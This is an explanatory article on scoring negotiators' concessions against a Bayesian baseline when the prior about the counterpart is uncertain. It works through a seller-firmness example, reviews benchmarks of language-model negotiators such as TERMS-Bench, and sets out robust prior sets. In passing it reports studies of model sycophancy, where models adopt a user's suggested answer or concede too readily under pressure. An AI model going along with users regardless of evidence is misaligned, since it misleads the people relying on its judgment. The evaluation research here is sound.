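# Judging a negotiator's concessions when the prior about the counterpart is uncertain

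## What a concession baseline is and how the prior enters it

A concession is a move towards the other side's terms, such as a buyer raising an offer or a seller lowering a demand. A concession baseline is the concession that a rational negotiator would have made with the same information. Any claim that a negotiator gave in too easily or held out too long depends on comparing what they actually did with this baseline.

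The comparison is difficult because negotiators seldom know each other's limits. When a seller insists on a high price, the buyer has to judge how likely the seller is to walk away from a lower offer. The evaluator has to judge this too, and may reach a different estimate.

The question has become practical now that researchers score language models as negotiators. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 language-model agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations. Below, *agent* means the negotiator under evaluation, whether a person or a model, and *counterpart* means the other party.

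### Why the final price is not enough

Suppose two buyers each pay 80 for the same item after the seller has twice refused to go lower. The first reasoned that a seller who refuses twice probably means it, while the second gave in because the seller kept pressing. The contracts are identical, so they don't show why each buyer agreed. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier tests of language-model negotiators for a similar gap: the tests measure how often the agent closes a deal and how much of the available gain it takes, but not the reasoning that led to those results.

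Insistence is hard to judge because it is both pressure and information. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty when studying sycophancy (the tendency of language models to go along with a user's views) in *BASIL*. They point out that a user's opinion is evidence and a rational agent should give it some weight, so a shift towards the user does not by itself show sycophancy.

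A concession baseline judges a concession by the evidence the negotiator had at the time, not by how the negotiation turned out. A buyer who gives in at the first sign of resistance may happen to have faced a seller who would never have moved, so the outcome can make an unsupported concession look justified. The baseline applies to bargaining a standard that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They hold that a change of mind should be judged by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

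Language models seem to err both by conceding too much and by conceding too little. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models playing Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two parties divide a pool of items that each values differently. Before further training, a model often conceded too much once it met resistance, but in some other runs it repeated nearly the same proposal until the counterpart walked away. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that premature concession may come from training on human ratings, because raters favour agreeable answers and agreeableness may carry over into bargaining. This is still a hypothesis, and a premature concession looks the same whether it comes from agreeableness or from bad reasoning.

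When the parties bargain over several issues, what a negotiator gets in return for a concession is a clue to whether it was justified. A negotiator who gives way on delivery dates, for example, can ask for something on price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that language-model agents typically gained nothing, or lost, on their own priorities in the turns where they moved towards the partner. When price is the only issue, this clue is unavailable. Every concession then gives the agent a worse price in return for only a better chance of a deal, so it can be justified only by the likelihood that the counterpart would not have accepted a smaller one.

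Judging negotiators only by how few concessions they make would reward stubbornness, and results from Shapira and colleagues on factual questions illustrate the problem. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 seem much more robust. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Opus 5 was resisting good advice as well as bad. The percentages themselves do not carry over to negotiation, which is a different task from answering factual questions.

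### Bargaining with private information

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models this situation with a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to them but have only an estimate of what it is worth to the other. Each submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers; otherwise there is no sale.

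The handbook survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) works through the case in which each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the most efficient equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.5, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.42, and they don't trade, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have left both better off. The parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and they lose 16% of the possible gains from trade.

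A failed deal does not prove that somebody was unreasonable, since both parties in that example played their best strategy. Ausubel and colleagues explain strikes and long lawsuits the same way. The parties have to learn about each other before they can find terms, and learning is slow because each has an incentive to misrepresent its position.

The formulas also rest on an assumption about what each side expects of the other. Chatterjee and Samuelson derive offers that depend on a party's own limit and on its assessment of the opponent's limit, so the rational offer changes with the range of values that is likely. The theory usually treats these assessments as common knowledge between the parties, which the survey lists as a weakness of the approach. Someone reading a transcript afterwards lacks this common knowledge.

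Two of the terms needed for scoring come from this literature. The counterpart's *type* is the hidden characteristics that matter for the negotiation, above all the lowest price it would accept. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, the type also includes how urgently the counterpart wants a deal and how aggressive its stance is. The *prior* is the set of probabilities assigned to the possible types before the negotiation starts.

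### A seller who insists on 80

A small example shows how the prior enters the score. A buyer values an item at 100. The seller demands 80 and is one of two types. A firm seller never takes less than 80. A flexible seller would take 60 but may pretend to be firm.

In each round the buyer asks for a lower price, and the seller either insists on 80 or gives way. A firm seller always insists. A flexible seller insists with probability 0.5, independently in each round. This probability is the *bluff rate*, the chance that a flexible counterpart acts like a firm one in a given round. A seller who gives way must be flexible, so the buyer can then safely offer 60. A seller who keeps insisting could be either type.

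After the seller has insisted on 80 some number of times, the buyer must either accept that price or make a final offer of 60, and either choice ends the negotiation. Accepting 80 guarantees the buyer a surplus (the value of the item minus the price) of 20. Offering 60 gives the buyer a surplus of 40 if the seller is flexible and accepts, or 0 if the seller is firm and walks away.

Write *q* for the probability, at that moment, that the seller is firm. The final offer is worth 40 × (1 − *q*) on average. Accepting is at least as good when

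20 ≥ 40 × (1 − *q*), that is, when *q* ≥ 1/2.

A buyer who cares only about expected surplus should therefore concede if the seller is more likely firm than flexible, and hold if the seller is more likely flexible. If each has probability 1/2, the two choices are equally good.

The threshold depends only on the payoffs. If the seller had demanded 90, accepting would leave the buyer only 10, and the buyer should hold out until *q* reached 3/4. With a demand of 70, the buyer should hold out until *q* reached 1/4. The idea is older than the bargaining models. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a 1959 lecture reprinted by RAND, describes a victim who chooses whether to resist or comply and a threatener who must make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) named such a threshold the "critical risk". That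 paper is about nuclear deterrence, and its critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

The buyer now needs a value for *q*. This is the *posterior*: the probability of a type after the counterpart's behaviour has entered the calculation through Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the seller is firm divided by the probability that it is flexible. In that form it reads

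posterior odds = prior odds × (chance that a firm seller insists ÷ chance that a flexible seller insists).

With the numbers above, the last factor is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so the odds that the seller is firm double each time the seller insists. If the seller insists twice, the odds quadruple.

The factor depends on the bluff rate. If flexible sellers insisted nine times out of ten, each insistence would raise the odds by only a ninth. If they always insisted, the buyer would learn nothing however long the seller went on. Cramton (1984), also titled *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, gives the economic reasoning. Any seller would like the buyer to think its valuation is high, so merely claiming that it is convinces nobody. To be convincing, a seller must do something that a seller with a low valuation would be unwilling to copy, such as putting up with a costly delay. Insistence is therefore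 evidence of firmness only to the extent that flexible sellers find it hard to keep up.

### One transcript, two verdicts

Suppose the seller has insisted twice and the buyer then accepts 80. Was that a mistake?

One evaluator has a street market in mind, where most sellers will lower their price, and sets the prior probability of a firm seller at 0.1. Out of 1,000 such sellers, 100 are firm and 900 are flexible. All 100 firm sellers insist twice. Of the flexible sellers, 450 insist in the first round and 225 insist again in the second. So 100 of the 325 sellers who insist twice are firm, which gives a posterior of 0.31, and the evaluator concludes that the buyer should not have conceded.

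Another evaluator thinks of a shop with printed prices and starts from a 0.4 probability that the seller is firm. Out of 1,000 sellers, 400 are then firm and 600 flexible, and after two rounds 150 of the flexible ones are still insisting. The posterior is 400 out of 550, or 0.73, so the buyer was right to concede.

| | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior that the seller is firm | 0.31 | 0.73 |
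| Surplus from accepting 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected surplus from a final offer of 60 | 27.7 | 10.9 |
| Baseline | hold | concede |
| Loss if the buyer accepts | 7.7 | 0 |
| Loss if the buyer holds | 0 | 9.1 |

The last two rows give the usual measure of how bad an error was and a name for each kind of error. The *loss* is the expected surplus the agent gave up compared with the best choice under a stated prior. *Capitulation* is conceding when the baseline choice is to hold, and *rigidity* is holding when the baseline choice is to concede. The buyer who accepted capitulated under the prior of 0.1 and lost 7.7 in expected surplus, but made no error under the prior of 0.4, where holding out would have been rigidity and lost 9.1.

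The transcript can't show which evaluator is right. The offers, the seller's behaviour and the payoffs are identical in the two columns, and both evaluators applied Bayes' rule correctly. The losses are also too large to dismiss, at more than a third of the 20 that the buyer could have had for certain. After two insistences, the verdict changes at a prior of 0.2 (the *tipping prior* for this transcript), and evaluators whose opinions about sellers don't differ much can fall on opposite sides of it.

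More rounds would help, but slowly. With a prior of 0.4, a single insistence raises the posterior to 0.57, which is enough to justify conceding. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior is still only 0.47 after three insistences, so the buyer should hold until the fourth.

One option is to use the agent's own prior. If the buyer really believed that 40% of sellers are firm, conceding was rational given that belief. Atwell and colleagues take roughly this approach to sycophancy. They ask a model for its probabilities and check whether its final belief follows from them by Bayes' rule. This tests consistency, but an agent that starts out convinced that nearly every seller is firm will pass the test and give in to nearly everyone, which an evaluator may want to catch. Stipulating the prior avoids this problem, but the baseline then depends on the prior chosen. Zhang and colleagues, who built a reference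 negotiator for their simulated market, call it optimal only for the prior and the counterpart behaviour they specified, and they do not claim that it shows how a human should negotiate.

### What the example leaves out

Using only two types is a drastic simplification, but it has a precedent. Cramton recounts that Fudenberg and Tirole used two possible values for each side in a two-period model of 1983, and even there found few if any general rules about how a change in circumstances alters the result. Suppose we add a third type to the example, a seller willing to take 70, and that after the insistences the probabilities are 0.4 for a firm seller, 0.3 for one who would take 70 and 0.3 for one who would take 60. A final offer of 70 is worth 30 × 0.6 = 18, an offer of 60 is worth 40 × 0.3 = 12, and accepting 80 is worth 20. The buyer should therefore concede, even though the seller is probably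 not firm. The threshold of 1/2 applies only to the two-type case with these payoffs, and with more types no single number can replace it.

The example also forces the buyer to decide now. If the buyer could listen for one more round, with the price of 80 still available afterwards, waiting might be better than either accepting or making a final offer. Under the prior of 0.4, there is a chance of about 0.14 that the seller gives way in that round, which brings the buyer a surplus of 40; otherwise the buyer accepts and gets 20. The average is 22.7, compared with 20 for accepting at once, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the surplus by more than 12%. Under the prior of 0.1, the extra round gains the buyer nothing, since the buyer would make the final offer of 60 whatever the seller did. Stalling may therefore be sensible under one prior and a waste of time under another, which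 a baseline restricted to accepting or making a final offer would miss.

Finally, the flexible seller in the example bluffs randomly at a fixed rate, but a real one may consider how the buyer will respond. A flexible seller who expects the buyer to concede after two insistences has good reason to insist twice. Once flexible sellers do that as reliably as firm ones, the buyer can no longer use two insistences to tell them apart.

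## The priors that tests of language-model negotiators assume

In the example of the seller who insists on 80, the prior is a single number, the probability that the seller is firm. Tests of language-model negotiators also assume priors, but the numbers are spread across several parts of the design, and some of them don't look like priors. The most detailed case is TERMS-Bench, which defines its own counterpart and publishes the rules the counterpart follows.

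### The counterpart in TERMS-Bench

The agent plays a buyer or a seller and bargains over one price for up to ten rounds. Its counterpart is a program that draws the three parts of its type before each negotiation: a reservation value (the lowest price a seller will accept, or the highest a buyer will pay), an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

Fixed formulas determine the counterpart's behaviour from its type. If the agent's offer is within the counterpart's limit, the counterpart is more likely to accept when the offer is more generous, its own urgency is higher or the deadline is closer. If it doesn't accept, it usually names a new price between its last one and its limit. A neutral counterpart with medium urgency moves about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit each time, so 41% of the original distance is left after three moves. A language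 model, GPT-5.2, puts the moves into words but can't change them.

These formulas play the same role as the bluff rate in the example, because they determine how strongly any behaviour counts as evidence about the counterpart's type. They also determine what the agent risks by holding out. The counterpart can break off the talks only from the halfway point onwards, and only when the agent's offer lies beyond its limit. Payoffs don't shrink with time. An agent that makes stingy offers within that limit therefore risks only running out of rounds. A baseline for this counterpart will favour patience more than a baseline for a seller who has other customers waiting.

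The prior is a mixture of three regimes, each supplying a third of the negotiations. In the *overlap* regime, the buyer's limit is above the seller's, so a deal is possible. The *urgency-shift* regime has the same price limits, but the counterpart tends to be in more of a hurry. In the *no-deal* regime, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so the right outcome is no agreement. The probability that no deal is possible is therefore 1/3 in the test. That figure comes from running 100 negotiations for each combination of regime and counterpart family, and is not an estimate of how often real negotiations have no possible deal.

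The six families are different settings of the same formulas:

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Messages | Chance of an aggressive stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | weaker | reflect the stance | 1/3 |
| Taciturn | weaker | neutral | 1/3 |
| Expressive | stronger | reflect the stance | 1/3 |
| Strategic | stronger | neutral | 1/3 |
| Stochastic | moderate, with noisy prices | reflect the stance weakly | 1/3 |
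| Adversarial | strongest | tense and pressing | 0.80 |

### An oracle with more information than the agent

Zhang and colleagues compare the agents with a reference policy they call the oracle, which they compute by dynamic programming. The calculation works backwards from the last round, finding the value of every available move in every state of knowledge. Accepting is worth the surplus at the counterpart's current price, and walking away is worth nothing. An offer is worth its surplus times the chance of acceptance, plus the value of carrying on if the counterpart replies with another price. The calculation averages these values over the counterpart's possible types, weighted by their current probabilities, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each reply. This extends the buyer's choice between accepting 80 and offering 60 to many types, prices and rounds.

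The agent gets much less information. Its input for each round lists its role and its own limit, the rounds remaining, the permitted prices, the counterpart's latest price and message, and up to six rounds of history. The input includes no probabilities, so the agent has to rely on its own assumptions about how common aggressive counterparts are and how often no deal is possible.

The oracle, by contrast, starts from the simulator's own probabilities for the family it is facing. Against an Adversarial counterpart, it begins with an 80% chance of an aggressive stance before any offers are made. The agents aren't told which family they have met, so even an agent that had memorised the test's design would have to start at 41%, the average over the six families. The oracle also has direct access to the tone and posture behind each message, while the agent sees only the wording. Part of the gap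 between agent and oracle therefore comes from this difference in information, and a concession the oracle would not have made may still have been the best choice given what the agent had to go on.

The oracle is also an approximation. To keep the calculation manageable, Zhang and colleagues replace the continuous range of types with a grid of five urgency levels, three stances and reservation values spaced 50 apart. That spacing is puzzling because their synthetic negotiations have a price range of 100 and a median overlap between the two limits of about 25, so one step of the grid would be twice as wide as a typical overlap. Yet their estimate of roughly 300 types implies about 20 reservation values, which would suit a price range of 1,000. Perhaps the appendix keeps a number from a different price scale. The inconsistency makes it hard to tell how much rounding error the baseline contains.

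### How far the models fell short

Among the 13 models, all available by spring 2026, GLM-5.1 earned the largest share of the oracle's surplus, 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Ten others earned between 56.6% and 72.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, earned 22.2%, less than the 31.3% earned by a mechanical rule that gives up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

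These percentages depend on how readily the counterpart concedes. Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus in the negotiations where a deal was possible, which implies that the oracle captured roughly 90%. An agent that always split the surplus equally would therefore score only about 55%. Someone who considers an equal split a good result would judge the same negotiations very differently.

Every model captured less surplus when the counterpart's messages reflected its stance than when they were neutral, although the price rules were the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to over-reaction, saying that the models conceded too much in response to friendly messages and became brittle in response to pressing ones. The difference was small, between 0.009 and 0.063 on a scale where 1 is the whole surplus, and for four of the 13 models it could be due to chance.

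To find out where the gap to the oracle comes from, Zhang and colleagues repeated the negotiations with extra information for the agent. They first supplied a summary of the correct posterior each round, and then, in a separate condition, the counterpart's true type. This splits the gap into parts:

oracle's payoff − agent's payoff = inference + uncertainty + control.

*Inference* is the agent's gain from receiving the posterior. *Uncertainty* is the further gain from learning the type. *Control* is the gap to the oracle that remains after that. The table shows each part as a percentage of the agent's own total gap, with some entries calculated by subtraction from 100%.

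| Agent | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

An agent that receives the posterior no longer needs its own prior, because the posterior already includes the evaluator's. Receiving it made almost no difference for Opus 4.7, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. These results don't show that the prior is unimportant. Zhang and colleagues point out that inference can account for little of the gap even when the agent's beliefs are poor, because the counterpart's type may matter little against some families or the model may be unable to turn probabilities into prices.

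The −31% for Opus 4.7 means that the model did better than the oracle once it knew the counterpart's type. A negotiator who knows the type should beat even a perfect oracle that has only probabilities. The result could also partly reflect error in the oracle, which the coarse grid gives some reason to suspect.

In the seller example with a prior of 0.4, holding is worth 10.9 after two insistences and accepting is worth 20, so the baseline accepts. A buyer who knows the type can accept 80 from a firm seller and offer 60 to a flexible one, which is worth 0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 40 = 25.5 on average. Now suppose a buyer holds without help, accepts after seeing the posterior, and chooses correctly after learning the type. Its unaided choice is worth 9.1 less than the baseline's. Inference accounts for 100% of this gap, uncertainty for 60% and control for −60%, even though the baseline is exactly right.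 Measuring the oracle's error requires comparing it with a policy that has the same information.

### The same models with Amazon prices

Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 of the models on prices from an Amazon catalogue of 831 products, which give a very different prior over reservation values. The overlap between the two limits typically covers a quarter of the permitted price range in the synthetic negotiations but just over 1% with Amazon prices, where the limits also lie near the bottom of the range instead of the middle. The ranking of the models by surplus hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order).

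This is good evidence that the ranking holds under one large change in the distribution of price limits, but much weaker evidence that it is robust to the prior in general. The distribution of stances and the formulas for the counterpart's behaviour stayed the same, so the test didn't vary how stubborn counterparts tend to be. The agents also received a description of the product, a reference price and the historical price range, so their information changed along with the prior.

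The models' shares of the surplus can also change while their order stays stable. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 60% of the available surplus to 49% and Kimi K2.6 from 60% to 50%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 64% to 67%. The correlation concerns the share of surplus, which the evaluator calculates from the two true limits without using the oracle, so it can't show whether a concession that looks excessive under one prior would still look excessive under another.

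In the synthetic negotiations, a test with more hard cases would have ranked the same models differently. Zhang and colleagues sorted the negotiations into five levels of difficulty, rating them harder if the overlap was narrow, the counterpart was aggressive or the agent was under greater time pressure. At the four easier levels, the ranking of the models closely matched the overall one, with correlations of at least 0.92. At the hardest level, the correlation dropped to 0.62. Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 from second to ninth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first.

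### An equilibrium benchmark with a disclosed prior

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tell their agents the prior. A seller whose production cost is 30 per unit negotiates with a buyer who can resell the product at 60, and they must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The prompt gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It also includes the payoff formulas and how much each side loses with every round of delay, but not how to update beliefs or which contract to offer. Language models play both sides, and the study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

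The baseline is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In equilibrium, the parties agree in the first round if the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller makes it, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in the second round. With both orders of play and both kinds of buyer equally common, the equilibrium averages 1.25 rounds, compared with 2.98 for the models.

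That comparison doesn't depend much on the prior. If the same pattern of play held for other mixes of buyers, the equilibrium would average 1.35 rounds with 30% high-demand buyers and 1.15 with 70%. The models would look slow in either case. But the prior can also change the form of the equilibrium, and it probably affects the contract a rational seller should offer more than it affects the number of rounds.

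Being slower than the equilibrium also doesn't mean that an agent bargained badly. The most capable models took the longest, 3.25 rounds, and their deals realised 98.9% of the possible surplus before the deduction for delay. The weakest group took 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0%. After the deduction, both groups were at about 65%, but Liang and Xu chose the size of the deduction themselves and treat it as a stress test.

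Their figures on loss-making contracts don't depend on a prior, because each side can calculate its own expected profit. In the weakest group, one party accepted a contract at a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and 0.0% in the strongest.

In one extension, Liang and Xu also varied the seller's prior directly, running 1,080 new negotiations with priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Because the prompt discloses the prior, changing it can affect both the models' behaviour and the equilibrium used to judge that behaviour.

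### Rerunning and rescoring

An evaluator can vary the prior by rerunning the negotiations with a different mix of counterparts, as the Amazon test and the extension by Liang and Xu both do. This shows how well an agent would do in another environment. The evaluator can also keep the transcripts and rescore them under a different prior, which shows whether the evaluator's judgment of the same conduct would change.

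Take two buyers with fixed habits in the market from the example. Both ask for a lower price twice. If the seller insists both times, the accommodating buyer accepts 80 and the tough buyer makes a final offer of 60. Their average surplus depends on how many sellers are firm:

| | 10% of sellers firm | 40% of sellers firm |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodating buyer | 33.5 | 29 |
| Tough buyer | 36 | 24 |

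The tough buyer does better in the first market and the accommodating buyer does better in the second, even though neither changes its behavior. A rerun can show this reversal. The two buyers do equally well when 20% of sellers are firm, which is the tipping prior for a concession after two insistences.

Rescoring the accommodating buyer's transcripts from the first market, with only the evaluator's prior changed, reproduces the two verdicts of the original example. Each acceptance of 80 has a loss of 7.7 under a prior of 0.1 and no loss under a prior of 0.4.

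An evaluator can sometimes test a different mix of counterparts without running new negotiations. If agents don't know the mix and treat each negotiation separately, changing it affects only how often each kind of negotiation occurs, so the evaluator can average the existing results with new weights. This would work for the regimes and families in TERMS-Bench, provided that the agents' instructions don't disclose how common each one is. It would not work for Liang and Xu's test, because a model told that the prior is 0.7 may bargain differently from one told that it is 0.5.

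Rescoring should also take fairly little computation where the counterpart is a program. The simulator records every offer and reply, and the oracle's calculation already assigns a value to each possible move. The loss from a concession is the value of the best move minus the value of the move the agent made. Changing the prior would mean rerunning the dynamic programming, which Zhang and colleagues consider feasible on a single machine, but not calling the language models again. Their published gap is a difference in average payoff over complete negotiations, so it doesn't show which concessions were mistakes. To find those, the evaluator would have to decide which priors were reasonable and then rescore each move.

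### Scores without a Bayesian baseline

Many evaluations measure results or behaviour directly, so they don't need a prior over the opponent's type. For example, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five frontier models play one another in 15,000 negotiations. They measured whether an agent refused deals at a loss, what share of the surplus it captured and how often it closed a deal. They also measured how extreme its opening offers were, how fast it conceded and how patient it was.

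The most successful model opened far from its own limit and then conceded enough to close, which gave it both the highest share of surplus and the highest deal rate. A cautious model that conceded readily had the lowest share and deal rate when it played the buyer. These results don't show that ready concession is irrational, because a test that measures only surplus still depends on a prior, which the evaluator implicitly sets by choosing the scenarios and opponents. The table of the two buyers has no Bayesian baseline either, and which buyer does better still depends on how many sellers are firm. Bergemann and colleagues found, for instance, that weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the zone of possible agreement is wider. A sample with a larger share of expensive items would have made those models look better.

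The lack of a baseline matters for training too. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, first to imitate example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but reduced the models' share. The researchers attribute this tradeoff to a reward that didn't distinguish a rational refusal from an irrational acceptance. Rewarding a model for following a concession baseline could supply that distinction, but the evaluator's prior would then affect how the model bargains as well as how it is scored.

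An agent's beliefs about its opponent can matter in a single negotiation without noticeably changing its average results. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent entered in a competition that rates agents by their payoffs, adjusted for the opponents they met. The agent estimates hidden characteristics of its opponent, such as patience. When Arnold replaced these estimates with fixed priors in simulations against 11 kinds of opponent, the average bargaining score went from 0.238 to 0.234 and the negotiation score from −0.251 to −0.262, both within the noise.

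In bargaining games, a single demand from an opponent had raised the agent's estimate of the opponent's discount factor (the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a round of delay) from 0.819 to 0.92. The agent therefore took the opponent to be far more patient and turned a fair opening offer into a large concession. Arnold judged that one offer was weak evidence and made the agent revise its estimates more slowly. That judgment concerns how far the estimate should move from its starting point of 0.819, which was simply the average of the discount factors on the agent's grid.

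## Choosing a set of reasonable priors and sweeping it

Before rescoring a negotiation, an evaluator has to decide which priors are reasonable, and that depends on what the score should measure. The evaluator could use the prior that generated the negotiations, the priors that the agent's information supports, or the prior that the agent states. These can lead to different verdicts on the same concession.

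### Whose prior counts

Suppose 10% of the sellers in a simulated market are firm. The buyer knows only that it will bargain with sellers on a general shopping site, and this information is compatible with any prior between 0.1 and 0.4 that a seller is firm. When the evaluator asks, the buyer says it expects 60% of sellers to be firm. The seller then insists once, and the buyer accepts a price of 80.

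Under the generating prior of 0.1, this is a capitulation with a loss of 12.7, because the posterior is only 0.18 and a final offer of 60 would have been worth 32.7 on average. The loss measures performance in one market, which matters to somebody deciding whether to use the agent there. But it partly reflects information that the buyer didn't have, as does the gap to the oracle in TERMS-Bench.

To judge the buyer's reasoning, the evaluator should use the priors that the buyer's information supports. After the counterpart insists once, conceding is right for priors above 1/3 and wrong for priors below it. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 includes priors on both sides of 1/3, so the evaluator can't tell from this information whether the buyer capitulated.

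Judging the buyer by the stated prior of 0.6 tests only whether the buyer acted consistently with it. The buyer did, because the posterior is 0.75. The mistake is the prior itself, which is well outside the range that the buyer's information supports. An evaluator who used only the generating prior would have recorded a loss without finding its cause.

If the agent knows the mix of counterparts, the prior used to generate them is also the one its information supports. Liang and Xu ensured this by stating the probability of high demand in the prompt. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, describe a laboratory experiment by Embrey and colleagues that also gave subjects this information. Some subjects faced a computer that never conceded. Subjects knew how likely this was and what strategy the computer followed, but not whether their own counterpart was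 the computer or a person. The evaluator of such an experiment doesn't need a set of priors for the share of computers, but does need to allow for people who imitate them, as Embrey's subjects did.

Stated beliefs need more caution, because the probabilities a model reports may have little to do with the prices it chooses. Zhang and colleagues had each agent estimate the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, and compared the estimates with the truth. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error of the 13 models (0.212, where 0 is perfect) but came ninth in surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest error (0.271) but came fifth. For every frontier model, the error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds.

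A belief reported in the middle of a negotiation is also a posterior, so the evaluator has to remove the effect of the evidence to recover the prior. For example, a buyer might report a probability of 0.73 that the seller is inflexible, or odds of 2.7, after the seller has insisted twice. If the buyer expects flexible sellers to bluff half the time, each insistence doubles the odds, so dividing by 4 gives a prior of 0.40. If the buyer expects them to bluff nine times out of ten, the prior is 0.69.

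Whether a concession was irrational depends on what the agent could reasonably have believed. The *prior set* should therefore contain the priors that the agent's information supports. A verdict is *robust* if it holds for every prior in the set.

### Ways to build the set

The method comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. It usually replaces the single prior with a set of priors, because what people know in advance doesn't determine a unique prior, and anyone who specifies one has to choose some of its features arbitrarily (*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, 2025).

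Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists four requirements that Berger set for a class of priors. It should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty, and extensible to problems with more dimensions. In the seller example, the prior is a single number *p*, the probability that the seller is firm, and all the usual classes can produce the same range:

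| Class | Formula | Settings that give 0.1 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | *p* is one of *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ | lowest entry 0.1, highest entry 0.4 |
| Interval | *a* ≤ *p* ≤ *b* | *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.4 |
| Epsilon-contamination | (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any prior | base prior 1/7, ε = 0.3 |
| Density ratio | *L*(type) ≤ weight(type) ≤ *U*(type), with weights then divided by their total | firm: 1 to 6; flexible: 9 |
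| Quantile | α ≤ probability of a group of types ≤ β | 10% to 40% of sellers take no less than 80 |

An evaluator with a few definite situations in mind, such as the street market (0.1) and the shop with printed prices (0.4), can use a finite list of priors. If an unknown share of the sellers behave like those in the market and the rest like those in the shop, any value in between is also possible, and the set becomes the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

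Epsilon-contamination starts from a best guess, called the base prior. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) describe ε as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. Here the base prior is that one seller in seven is firm, and ε is 0.3, so the base prior gets a weight of 0.7. The other 0.3 can be split between firm and other sellers in any way. If none of it goes to firm sellers, *p* is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. If all of it does, *p* is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The range extends much further above the base prior of 0.14 than below it because 0.14 is close to zero.

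A density-ratio class gives each type a lower and an upper weight. The weights needn't add up to 1, since only their ratios matter. If flexible sellers have a weight of 9 and firm sellers a weight between 1 and 6, *p* runs from 1/10 to 6/15. This class is convenient for long negotiations because, as *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* explains, Bayesian updating turns one density-ratio class into another. After two insistences, the flexible weight drops from 9 to 2.25, and the firm weights still run from 1 to 6. However, Pericchi says the limits can be very hard to assess.

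Quantiles are easier to ask people about, because they correspond to questions such as "What share of sellers would take 70 or less?" But they leave the rest of the prior unconstrained. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price can be anything up to 80, and the evaluator knows only that it is exactly 80 for 10% to 40% of sellers. One permitted prior puts 10% of sellers at 80 and 90% at 79. A buyer who believes this should accept 80 before the seller has insisted even once, because accepting is worth 20 and the best final offer, 79, is worth only 21 × 0.9 = 18.9. Few people would find this prior credible. Adding a second quantile, that at least 55% of sellers would take 60, rules it out. A final offer of 60 is then worth at least 40 × 0.55 = 22, so accepting at once is a mistake again.

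Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors from a reasonable class of priors, which may include priors that nobody would hold. For scoring concessions, each prior in the set has to be reasonable on its own, because a single prior is enough to excuse a concession.

Benchmarks with continuous types can use a parametric class, which is a family of distributions described by a few adjustable numbers. For example, Zhang and colleagues draw the counterpart's urgency from a beta distribution, and an evaluator could vary the two numbers that determine its shape. A parametric class is simple to compute with and explain, but it may be too narrow to include all the reasonable priors.

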